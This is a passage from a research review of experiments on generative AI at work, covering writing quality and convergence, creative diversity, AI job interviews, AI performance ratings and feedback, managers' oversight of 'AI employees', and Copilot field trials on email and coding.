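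The group without ChatGPT averaged 27 minutes on the second task. The group with access took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher, or 0.45 standard deviations. A gain of that size typically lifts an average writer above about two thirds of those working without AI.

Weaker writers gained most. Those with a low grade on the first task gained one to two points on the second and finished about ten minutes sooner, while those with a high grade kept it and saved as much time. But hardly anyone had improved ChatGPT's text. A third of the group said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and those who edited spent 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Longer editing did not bring better grades, and the texts scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. Grades became more similar because most people were submitting ChatGPT's writing. In *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity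 and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) suspect that passive pasting explains much of the time saved in experiments on simple tasks.

These results are also relevant to Fahn, Li and Sun's argument that AI can turn demanding jobs into undemanding ones if it saves more effort on satisfactory work than on excellent work. With AI, a satisfactory press release took very little effort, and graders noticed no improvement from the extra minutes of editing. Most of the editing was superficial, however, so the experiment cannot show what more thorough editing would have achieved.

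### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that AI was involved. Compared with writing alone, access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness by 9.0%, and access to one idea raised them by less. Usefulness here meant mainly whether the story could become a publishable book.

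Before writing, participants took a quick creativity test in which they listed ten words as different in meaning as possible. Receiving five AI ideas raised the ratings of low scorers' stories by 10.7% for novelty and 11.5% for usefulness, which brought them level with those of high scorers, whose ratings barely changed. Writers who received AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than those who did not.

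The stories also became more alike. To measure this, researchers use a program that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. A common measure of variety is 1 minus a text's average similarity to the others in its set.

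Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of all the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases equal about 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI. The scores don't measure whether a reader would notice the difference.

They explain the result by anchoring, which means that a first suggestion pulls later choices towards it. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than stories by writers without it. When many people anchor on related suggestions from one model, their work becomes more alike even though they haven't copied each other, but each writer still benefits. An agency that takes its campaign concept from a model may well improve its pitch, but if five competing agencies do so,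 the client may see five versions of much the same concept.

Researchers have also found convergence in other kinds of text. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found in 2024 that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. That year, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas people generated with ChatGPT clustered together.

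### Ghostwriter or sounding board

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, compared two ways of using a language model to write advertising copy. The model either did most of the writing, as a ghostwriter, or commented on what the person had written, as a sounding board. Experts and non-experts took part. Chen and Chan ran the finished advertisements on major social media platforms and counted the clicks.

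Using AI as a sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements and made their content more like the experts'. Using it as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan again found signs of anchoring in the texts. Noy and Zhang's strongest writers, however, did no worse when they handed in ChatGPT's text. The outcome measures may explain the difference, because a grader can reward a competent report that resembles others, while an advertisement has to catch someone's attention.

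Using AI drafts should harm experts' writing only as long as the drafts are worse than their own, and this has begun to change. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to write short passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models did the same. The writers then compared pairs of passages without knowing where they came from. When the models were given only a prompt with examples, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI's writing under both conditions.

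Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran two advertising studies with 1,200 participants in all, reported in *LLM-Generated Ads*. AI-written advertisements matched those of human experts when tailored to a reader's personality, and beat them when designed to persuade through principles such as authority and scarcity. Chen and Chan's finding may no longer hold for the best current systems, but these results do not overturn it, since neither of these newer experiments tested experts working with a model.

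### Whether the early results hold up

Weaker performers have continued to gain more from AI on tasks where it can do most of the work. Between September and November 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read an email from a boss about a business problem, study several sources of information and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. It raised the scores of people with little or no education beyond secondary school by 1.24 standard deviations and those of the better educated by 0.83, narrowing the gap between the two groups from 0.55 to 0.14 standard deviations.

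Cruces and colleagues also list studies in which AI helped stronger performers more. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs who received AI advice, strong performers gained and weak ones lost, and in a university debating competition the abler debaters gained more. Most of Noy and Zhang's participants simply submitted the model's answer, but the entrepreneurs had to turn general advice into decisions about their own businesses, and the debaters had to argue in person. Merola and colleagues similarly write that AI narrows gaps in simple tasks and sometimes widens them in complex work that needs judgement.

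The loss of variety depends on who supplies the ideas. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had stories written in stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person handled each stage, and for others a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo did. Independent raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. The all-human stories scored 0.53 for variety and the all-AI stories 0.19. People who revised a story often removed or changed parts of the plot, while the model mostly reworded what was there. Rewording can raise measured variety without changing the story, so the real gap is probably wider than measured.

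Li, Hu and colleagues then gave a person one role in an otherwise automated chain. The variety of the final stories was 0.40 when the person revised, 0.36 when the person planned, 0.28 when the person wrote the draft and 0.21 when the person only reviewed. The average creativity rating was lowest, at 4.54, when people revised, although the differences between the mixed chains were not statistically significant. Planning gave the best balance of variety and creativity. A person's draft lost much of its variety as the model reworked it, and the model made little use of people's comments. This complements Chen and Chan's finding that an AI's comments improved a novice's writing.

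*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a similar result for metaphors. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote alone, with ideas from AI, or with AI polishing their own ideas. AI ideas raised the ratings of individual metaphors but made the set less varied, while polishing preserved its variety. Only non-native speakers writing in their own language gained in both ratings and variety from AI ideas. Models that imitated a diverse group of people produced less variety than any of the human groups.

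In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), trained judges rated 1,212 ideas from three open-ended tasks. Ideas that pairs of AI systems developed together scored higher on creativity and novelty than those from human pairs or a single AI. The Center for AI Safety's agents used a similar arrangement, in which a second agent criticised their work. An employer may therefore get one good product idea from two models, but still has reason to ask people for twenty different ones.

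It is harder to say what counts as better with images. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), creative professionals rated the output of recent models in fields such as brand design and advertising images. They agreed unanimously that an image from GPT-Image-1.5 followed its brief, and largely agreed that it was usable. Their scores for an image from Flux-2-Pro ranged from 1 to 4 for visual appeal and from 2 to 5 for usability. An average would hide this kind of disagreement, which art directors have to settle as part of their job.

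### What writers would pay for the help

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, measured how much pay people would give up for AI help. They offered 379 online workers a choice between $3 to write a short essay or story alone and a randomly chosen sum, between $1.50 and $4.50, to write it with ChatGPT. For some, ChatGPT wrote the first draft, and for others it only polished their sentences. The pay cut at which people were equally likely to choose either offer was $0.85 for drafting and $0.10 for polishing. Confident writers valued the help less.

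| Help from ChatGPT | Confident writers | Less confident writers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting an essay | $0.17 | $0.68 |
| Drafting a story | $1.01 | $1.36 |
| Polishing an essay | $0.08 | $0.26 |
| Polishing a story | −$0.36 | $0.43 |

The negative figure means that confident story writers wanted an extra 36 cents to accept AI polishing. Time saved cannot explain why writers would accept lower pay for AI drafting. Li, Liang and colleagues estimate that, with a pay cut of $0.85, writers would have finished 2.4 minutes sooner but earned $1.71 less per hour. They presumably accepted lower pay for an easier task, or for a better chance at the $2 bonus for the top tenth of texts.

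Writers whose first draft came from ChatGPT felt less able to express themselves and were less willing to take responsibility for errors such as misinformation. However, they had chosen to work that way, so part of the difference may come from the kind of writers who made that choice.

### From producing to choosing, and who feels like the author

Noy and Zhang left open whether a company would get the best advertising from one senior manager directing ChatGPT or from ten juniors who write prompts and edit. Their results favour the senior manager, because the participants' editing made no difference that graders could detect. Weaker writers gained the most from ChatGPT, but an employer could have had the same text without them. If employers respond to that, junior staff will lose drafting work first, and the people who stay will set the brief, choose among versions and make the final changes.

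People can learn to give AI better instructions. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 knowledge workers wrote two professional documents with AI. For the first, some of them had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote anything. They produced better documents than the others, and they kept this advantage on the second, when they no longer had to do this planning. They also rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding, so a firm that chooses software by staff satisfaction might reject the version that produces better work.

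Li, Hu and colleagues' participants enjoyed the task less when they only reviewed the AI's stories than when they wrote a draft. The reviewers did not feel that they had contributed less, although their comments barely changed how varied the stories were.

People usually feel less like the author as the AI's share of the text grows. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people felt less ownership the less they wrote, and whole paragraphs suggested by AI could raise quality while lowering ownership. Academic writers tended to tie their sense of ownership to the ideas, and creative writers to the language. Having the person plan and the model write, which did best in Li, Hu and colleagues' chains, would therefore weaken a novelist's or copywriter's sense of ownership more than a researcher's.

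Personalized tools can make this worse. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) compares two groups who wrote with AI. For one group, the AI was tailored to passages they had highlighted while reading. That group relied on the AI more, edited less and gave themselves less credit. Their average rating for ownership was 3.72, against 4.80 in the other group.

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 American and 250 British adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In the British group, feelings of authenticity averaged 6.21 out of 7 for the solo work and 4.97 for the AI-assisted one. Guilt was low for both, at 1.41 for the solo work and 1.84 for the AI-assisted one. Participants chose which works to recall, and they may have used AI for the ones they cared about less. Most of the American participants had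 not been paid for either work, and people may feel differently about paid work such as copywriting.

People's feelings about a text are also a poor guide to who made it. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which participants generated and developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, they were worse at remembering which ideas had been their own, especially if they had mixed the two ways of working. Any contract that divides credit by contribution would need better evidence than the writer's memory.

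### Short tasks, careers and markets

Noy and Zhang chose tasks that suited ChatGPT, since anyone could describe them in a short prompt and they needed neither inside knowledge nor strict factual accuracy. They paid participants for the quality of a single text, whereas employees work for promotion and to keep their jobs, which may depend on visible effort or a recognisable style. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the participants who had been offered ChatGPT were using it at work, compared with 18% of the others. About a third of the non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers or products. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined the results of many studies and estimated an average productivity gain of 17%. They found some evidence that experiments show larger gains than studies that compare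 users and non-users without random assignment.

A single session gives little evidence of how AI affects skill. Cruces and colleagues tested their participants again without AI, immediately after the main task. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Heavy users of the assistant did well only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves, but participants chose how hard to work, so effort may not explain the result. A junior copywriter who lets a model adapt every text for three years may lose practice in a way that no same-day test could detect.

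Experiments also hold the price of the work fixed. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy depends on whether the technology raises the wages of lower-paid workers or of those who already earn most, which an experiment with set fees cannot measure. Li, Liang and colleagues offered $3 to anyone who wrote alone, but the average writer would have accepted $2.15 if ChatGPT wrote the first draft. A client who knows this can offer everyone $2.15 and keep the other 85 cents, while the writer gets an easier task.

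## Experiments on supervising, assessing and deciding

Researchers have tested AI on the parts of a manager's job that involve judging and talking to people. Most of these tests use structured tasks with results that can be counted, such as a standard job interview. Researchers have also studied how managers behave when AI does part of their team's work.

### Interviewing job applicants

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice, told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the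 same interview guide as the recruiters. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the results of a standardised test before deciding whether to offer a job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that the experiment covered 70,884 applications, of which 53,660 were assigned to one type of interviewer without a choice.

About 870 of every 10,000 applicants received an offer after a human interview, compared with 973 of every 10,000 after an AI interview, a 12% increase. AI interviews also led to 18% more job starts and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60% of PSG's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be worse, and about half had predicted worse retention.

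Recruiters scored AI interviews higher than human ones, at 2.01 out of 3 on average compared with 1.90, because fewer applicants got the lowest score and more got the middle one. More generous scoring could explain the extra offers, but if those offers had gone to weaker applicants, more of the new staff should have left early. Instead, among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the gains to more consistent interviews, although AI interviews met their standard for completeness only slightly more often than human ones (42% compared with 39%). Speed may also have helped, because the AI was available at any hour and PSG tries to reach applicants before competing employers do.

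Recruiters trusted an interview less if they had not conducted it. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points after a human interview and by 7.1 points after an AI interview. For the language test, the figures were 11.5 and 13.7 points. Recruiters also took longer to decide after AI interviews. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days, and the whole process took 22 days instead of 19. Applicants got an interview sooner with AI but then waited longer for a recruiter to review it. Xu and colleagues include this kind of checking work in their model.

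How much AI interviews save depends on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in the Philippines, and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs $6.37, the AI would recoup a $10,000 set-up cost after 2,000 to 3,000 interviews. These figures cover only the interview, not the recruiter's review.

Given a choice of interviewer, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and they scored slightly lower on both tests than those who picked a person. Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical problems. In a survey, 3.3% of respondents reported gender discrimination after an AI interview and 6.0% after a human one, but the second figure represents only 22 people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit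 of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service, which found equality overall but disparities by salary, by age and among people with particular combinations of characteristics.

The experiment covers one firm, one country and one kind of job. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment ended, told Chicago Booth that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. An agency hiring an art director has far fewer applicants and wants to see how they defend their work. Good applicants may also refuse a long AI interview. In *Better Together* (2025), four real job advertisements drew 4,323 applications. The researchers invited every applicant to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes, and only 1,108 completed it. Those people may have wanted the job more, so an employer who compares them with other applicants could mistake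 an existing difference for an effect of the interview.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that recorded interviews, in which applicants answer questions without a live interviewer, are replacing face-to-face ones, and that employers now widely use AI to assess the answers.

### Grading work and giving feedback

AI assesses people well only when it has objective evidence. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with three kinds of evidence. They first asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies on a five-point scale, a task with no agreed standard. The ratings resembled managers' appraisals, which cluster at or just above the middle grade and rarely include the lowest grades. Even when the instructions said that the worst fifth should get a 1, the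 model gave only 0.2% of the executives that grade. Rating five executives at a time raised the share to 0.8%. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn this leniency from texts in which people seldom write harshly about leaders.

For job applications, the researchers created a standard by having the model write applications at five levels of quality. A separate copy of the model graded them too generously when it saw them one at a time. When it saw five together and had to sort them into fifths, it used all five grades about equally often, and its average error fell from about 0.7 to 0.5 of a point. But the same model wrote and graded the applications, so both steps may have relied on the same idea of a good application.

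The objective evidence came from an earlier experiment in which online workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Raters saw a worker's score on one page and had to estimate the score on all ten. One page is partly luck, so a good estimate lies between the page score and the average for all workers, which was 42.5%. The model's ratings almost exactly followed this rule:

rating = 42.5 + 0.525 × (page score − 42.5)

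The model gave a rating of 36 to a worker shown with 30% and 57 to one shown with 70%, both very close to the best possible estimate. Human raters with the same information differed widely from one another. They added almost 10 points when they knew that the rating would decide the worker's bonus, while the model's ratings did not change. The model's error was about 9 points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and about 13 points smaller with one.

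Few professionals do work that can be scored by counting and compared with a known average. Appraising a copywriter's year is more like rating chief executives, a task on which the model was as lenient as managers are. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge was also too lenient, accepting far more AI work than human judges did. In an article that the American Association for Physician Leadership republished in 2026, Dellarocas argues that managers who write appraisals with AI have no better evidence than before. Every review now sounds equally convincing, however, so readers can no longer spot the careless ones. Dellarocas would rather use AI to find decision memos and other records of what the employee did.

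Business strategies are just as hard to score. Using material from a start-up accelerator and a competition, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim reported in 2024 that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Matching investors is a weaker test than predicting which companies succeed, because investors often back companies that fail.

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, tested how AI feedback affects performance in an experiment with 265 employees of a financial services company, before the current generation of chatbots existed. They randomized whether AI or a manager produced each employee's feedback and, separately, which of the two the employee was told had produced it. Employees with AI feedback performed 12.9% better than those with a manager's, probably because the AI pointed out more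 mistakes and suggested more corrections for each. Employees who believed their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse, whoever had produced it. They trusted the feedback less and worried more about being replaced, although the effect was weaker among long-serving staff. If the two effects simply combine, openly using AI feedback still raises performance by about 7%. But a company interested only in output would gain more by concealing the AI, which disclosure laws would prevent.

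Having a manager deliver the AI's feedback may help. In a field experiment in Jia's *From Overwhelmed to Empowered*, employees who received AI feedback through their managers performed better than those whose managers trained them without AI. The benefit was greater when managers had built strong personal relationships with their staff, because those employees valued the feedback more and acted on it more fully. The relationship mattered only when employees were unsure how good the feedback was. Part of the benefit therefore depends on trust between managers and staff.

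### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

Some organisations now give AI agents a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. These agents often use the same technology as ordinary AI tools. To test whether the label alone changes how managers check work, the researchers gave them 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, while others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or from Alex, a recently hired person.

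Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no detectable difference on average. It did matter among those whose organisations already list AI agents:

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
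| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged passages that really are errors, with recall (R), the share of all errors that the manager finds:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A manager who flags ten passages in documents with 15 errors, six of them correctly, has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.48.

Managers earned money for requesting another review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost money if they had found more. By that rule, the extra requests were reasonable in themselves, since managers in these organisations made the right choice more often when the label said "AI employee". Managers found only about 40% of the errors on average, so a second review was usually worth requesting. But if each reviewer checks less and passes more on, the firm pays for two reviews that together may be little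 better than one careful review.

The label "human employee" did not have these effects, so managers were not simply treating ALEX-3 like a junior colleague. Garicano argues that managers will remain partly because someone has to take the blame. In this experiment, managers assigned about a quarter of the responsibility to a program that nobody can discipline or dismiss. One manager told the researchers that when AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person accountable for each agent.

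The paper is a preliminary draft, and its main result comes from a minority of the sample. If the survey's 23% also applies to the 813 managers, each label had only about 60 managers from organisations that list AI agents. These organisations tend to be larger and are more often in technology. The researchers checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern, and found that none did.

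### Managers as gatekeepers

Team managers often decide how much their staff use the AI software their company buys. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested how information about AI changes managers' plans. They recruited about 2,000 managers online, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, and registered their analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned 40% of the managers to watch a video of neutral facts about AI companies, 30% to watch one on research into AI's productivity gains, and 30% to watch one on evidence that AI may displace workers. Each video lasted about two minutes.

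The video on displacement lowered managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the average of the neutral group. The video also lowered staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, and by more among managers who had planned to hire. Merritt and colleagues think that such news makes managers want to keep things as they are. After the video, managers saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, which accounts for their reluctance to adopt it. The researchers could not explain the fall in staffing intentions.

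The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers were already convinced. At the start, more than 70% were positive about AI, about three quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, and only 13% expected it to displace labour. The video did increase support for AI among managers whose teams rarely used it or whose executives gave it little backing.

Managers reported these intentions minutes after watching a video, and some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. The experiment shows that managers' plans can change, but not that reluctant managers have slowed adoption in any company. For evidence of obstruction, Merritt and colleagues cite a study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers misled the owners about a cost-saving technology and adoption stayed low. If the experiment's results carry over to companies, executives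 who publicly promise that AI will replace staff may make their own managers less willing to introduce it.

### The penalty for being known to use AI

A manager can welcome AI and still think less of the people who use it. In experiments published in 2025, Reif and co-authors found that people who used AI at work expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and that others did see them that way.

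A later experiment found a similar penalty for managers. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 employed people in Hungary to imagine receiving a performance review. Everyone read the same text, which praised the employee for meeting deadlines and asked for more attention to joint discussions. Only the description of how the supervisor had produced it varied. Participants reacted worst to feedback that AI had written and the supervisor had sent unchanged. They felt worse about it and expected it to do less for their motivation, their performance and their relationship with the supervisor. Feedback that the supervisor had written and AI had polished did about as well as feedback without AI, and AI drafts that the supervisor had reviewed generally fell in between. General anxiety about AI explained little of this. The situation was imaginary, and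 the researchers recruited participants through social media and their own contacts, so the size of the effect in a real working relationship is uncertain.

Readers usually see only the finished text, so the penalty falls mainly on people who admit to using AI. The writers in Li, Liang and colleagues' study valued a ChatGPT draft far more than polishing. If Marót and colleagues' result also holds for other kinds of writing, people have the most reason to hide the help they value most. Pay gives them another reason to hide it, because an analyst who reveals that AI now does half of a report also shows the employer how much its alternatives to employing that analyst have improved.

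An employer's order to use AI removes neither reason for hiding its use. Employees can obey the order and still hide how much of a text the model wrote, especially if the manager who appraises them sees AI use as lazy. The employer then cannot tell which drafts need checking for AI errors, or whether the time saved came from the software or the staff.

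## Trials inside companies: what happens to the working week

Office software records when employees open emails, join meetings and edit documents, even if they hide from their manager how much of a text AI wrote. Researchers have used these records to study how people work after their employer gives them AI. Most experiments give participants one task that suits the tool, but employees in a company have to work out for themselves which parts of the job to use it for, and the employer decides whether to change anything else.

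### An assistant for email, documents and meetings

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Word that could summarise long email exchanges, draft replies and documents, and take meeting notes. The participants were mostly analysts, project managers and other professionals in early or mid-career. Most firms kept to the random assignment for about six months, and none required people to use the assistant for particular tasks.

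| Per week | Before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside normal hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
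| Documents completed as main author | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

The only statistically significant changes were that people spent less time on email, both overall and in the evening. They answered as many emails as before, and did not write more documents or take on different responsibilities.

Regular users are those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Comparing them directly with their colleagues would mislead, because keen users differ from other staff in many ways. The researchers instead scaled up the average effect of receiving a licence:

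saving per regular user = average saving / increase in the share of regular users

The two email figures imply that licences raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, and 1.29 / 0.36 is about 3.6. The calculation assumes that occasional users saved nothing, so 3.6 hours is too high if they saved a little. In the latest version of the paper, the estimated saving is two hours a week among people who used the assistant.

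People used Copilot most in Teams, yet their meetings took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that shortening a weekly meeting takes everyone's agreement, whereas people can change how they handle their own inbox. The median participant had only one close colleague with a licence. People who received Copilot became slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which they can do without consulting anyone. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on 56 firms, suggests that automatic summaries may also lead people to move work such as brainstorming into meetings, but the kinds of meeting they attended hardly changed.

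If coordination is the obstacle, people with more licensed colleagues should have changed more. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference, but the test was weak because even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot. Documents with several authors took an average of 12 days from first edit to completion, and regular Copilot users finished them about three days sooner, which may reflect a change in teamwork.

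Use depended heavily on the employer. On average, participants used Copilot in 75% of weeks at the firm with the highest use and in 6.3% at the firm with the lowest. The employer explains about 26% of the variation in use, while people's earlier habits in email, meetings and documents explain 12% and their industry less than 5%. Dillon and colleagues could not observe training or management, so their result fits differences in training as well as it fits Merritt and colleagues' view that managers act as gatekeepers.

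The logs do not record the quality of the work or what people did with the hours they saved. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although the finding that the work itself stayed the same is unlikely to help sales.

### When AI speeds up the main work

For most professionals email is overhead, so saving time on it need not change what the job consists of, but a tool that speeds up the main work might. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied such a tool among 187,489 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They were interested in maintainers, who run open-source projects (software that anyone may use and change). For maintainers, they write, "the reward for good core work is more managerial work." Besides writing code, maintainers answer requests, review other people's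 contributions and organise the project.

In June 2022 GitHub gave free access to its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, to maintainers whose place in an internal ranking passed a cut-off. Developers just on either side of the cut-off are very similar, so later differences between them probably come from the assistant. Over the following two years, those with free access spent a larger share of their activity on coding and a smaller share on project management, which fell by 24.9% according to MIT Sloan. They also worked more on their own and tried more new things. Developers who had been weaker to begin with changed more.

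Hoffmann and colleagues' model explains why they could not predict the change in management work beforehand. If a person gives equal weight to both kinds of work, it reduces to

hours of management = H / (1 + p^(1−σ))

H is the person's total hours, p is the time a piece of coding now takes as a fraction of what it took before, and σ measures how readily the person swaps one kind of work for the other. For example, if someone splits 40 hours equally between coding and management and AI halves the time a piece of coding takes, p is 0.5. If σ is 2, management falls from 20 hours to about 13. If σ is 0.5, the two kinds of work complement each other, so extra code brings extra management, which rises to about 23 hours. If σ is 1, both stay at 20 hours.

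Maintainers behaved as if σ were above 1. They can usually leave a stranger's request unanswered for a while, but team leaders in companies cannot postpone appraisals or disputes between colleagues as easily. The same assistant might therefore leave team leaders with more management to do. Hoffmann and colleagues expect their result to carry over to other knowledge work, partly because it held for both volunteers and people working on behalf of an employer. Their measure is a share of recorded activities, so extra coding lowers the share of management even if the hours spent on management stay the same.

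If staff solve more problems alone, their managers may need to spend less time on them, and Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that hierarchies could become flatter as a result. An early anecdote supports this. In Employee Benefit News' *Generative AI boosts worker productivity 14%, study finds*, Raymond, one of the researchers who studied an AI assistant at a customer service firm, said that managers there no longer spent 20 to 30 hours a week coaching employees and might take on larger teams. This fits Farach's model, in which managers spend less time on each subordinate and supervise more of them. But the study's data had not captured what Raymond described, and nobody in that study or Hoffmann's counted how many people reported to each manager.

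### Asking a colleague or asking the AI

Maintainers with a coding assistant collaborated less, but employees given an assistant at a European technology services firm collaborated more. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial there with 316 employees in 42 teams. The researchers randomly chose whole teams to receive an assistant customised with the company's own knowledge, while the other teams worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had more working contacts and exchanged knowledge with them more often.

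Specialists gained more as sources of knowledge, and generalists gained more in the number of projects they completed. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, an earlier version of the paper, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff. The researchers did not study appraisals, but an employer who appraises people by completed projects would reward the sales staff, even though some of their extra projects may have depended on answers from technical support.

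It is less clear why people talked to each other more. The researchers argue that AI frees time for collaboration and makes each person more useful to others, but in the earlier version they described AI as a translator that makes collaboration easier. The explanation changed while the results stayed the same, so it is an interpretation that the trial did not test directly. The type of tool may be part of the reason. Someone who asks a general chatbot may no longer need to ask a colleague, whereas an assistant that draws on the company's own documents might show whose expertise is relevant.

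*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the first effect. Using language models for work tasks reduced people's intention to ask colleagues for help. Intentions are weaker evidence than the three months of real contact measured in the European trial, but that trial covers one firm and only 42 teams. A field experiment by researchers at Georgetown and Oxford, registered as *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, may help settle the matter. It is scheduled for July 2026 to February 2027, and the researchers plan to measure how often, and at what stage of the work, people consult teammates and supervisors.

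Which effect is larger matters a good deal for junior staff. A beginner who asks a senior colleague how to fix a paragraph also learns how that colleague thinks, and the loss of that conversation would not show up in logs or project counts.

### Work that expands

Dillon and colleagues' participants saved time and kept the same duties, but Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, saw people use AI to do more at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They studied the company from April to December 2025 and published their first findings in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they were on site two days a week and interviewed about forty people from engineering, product, design and operations.

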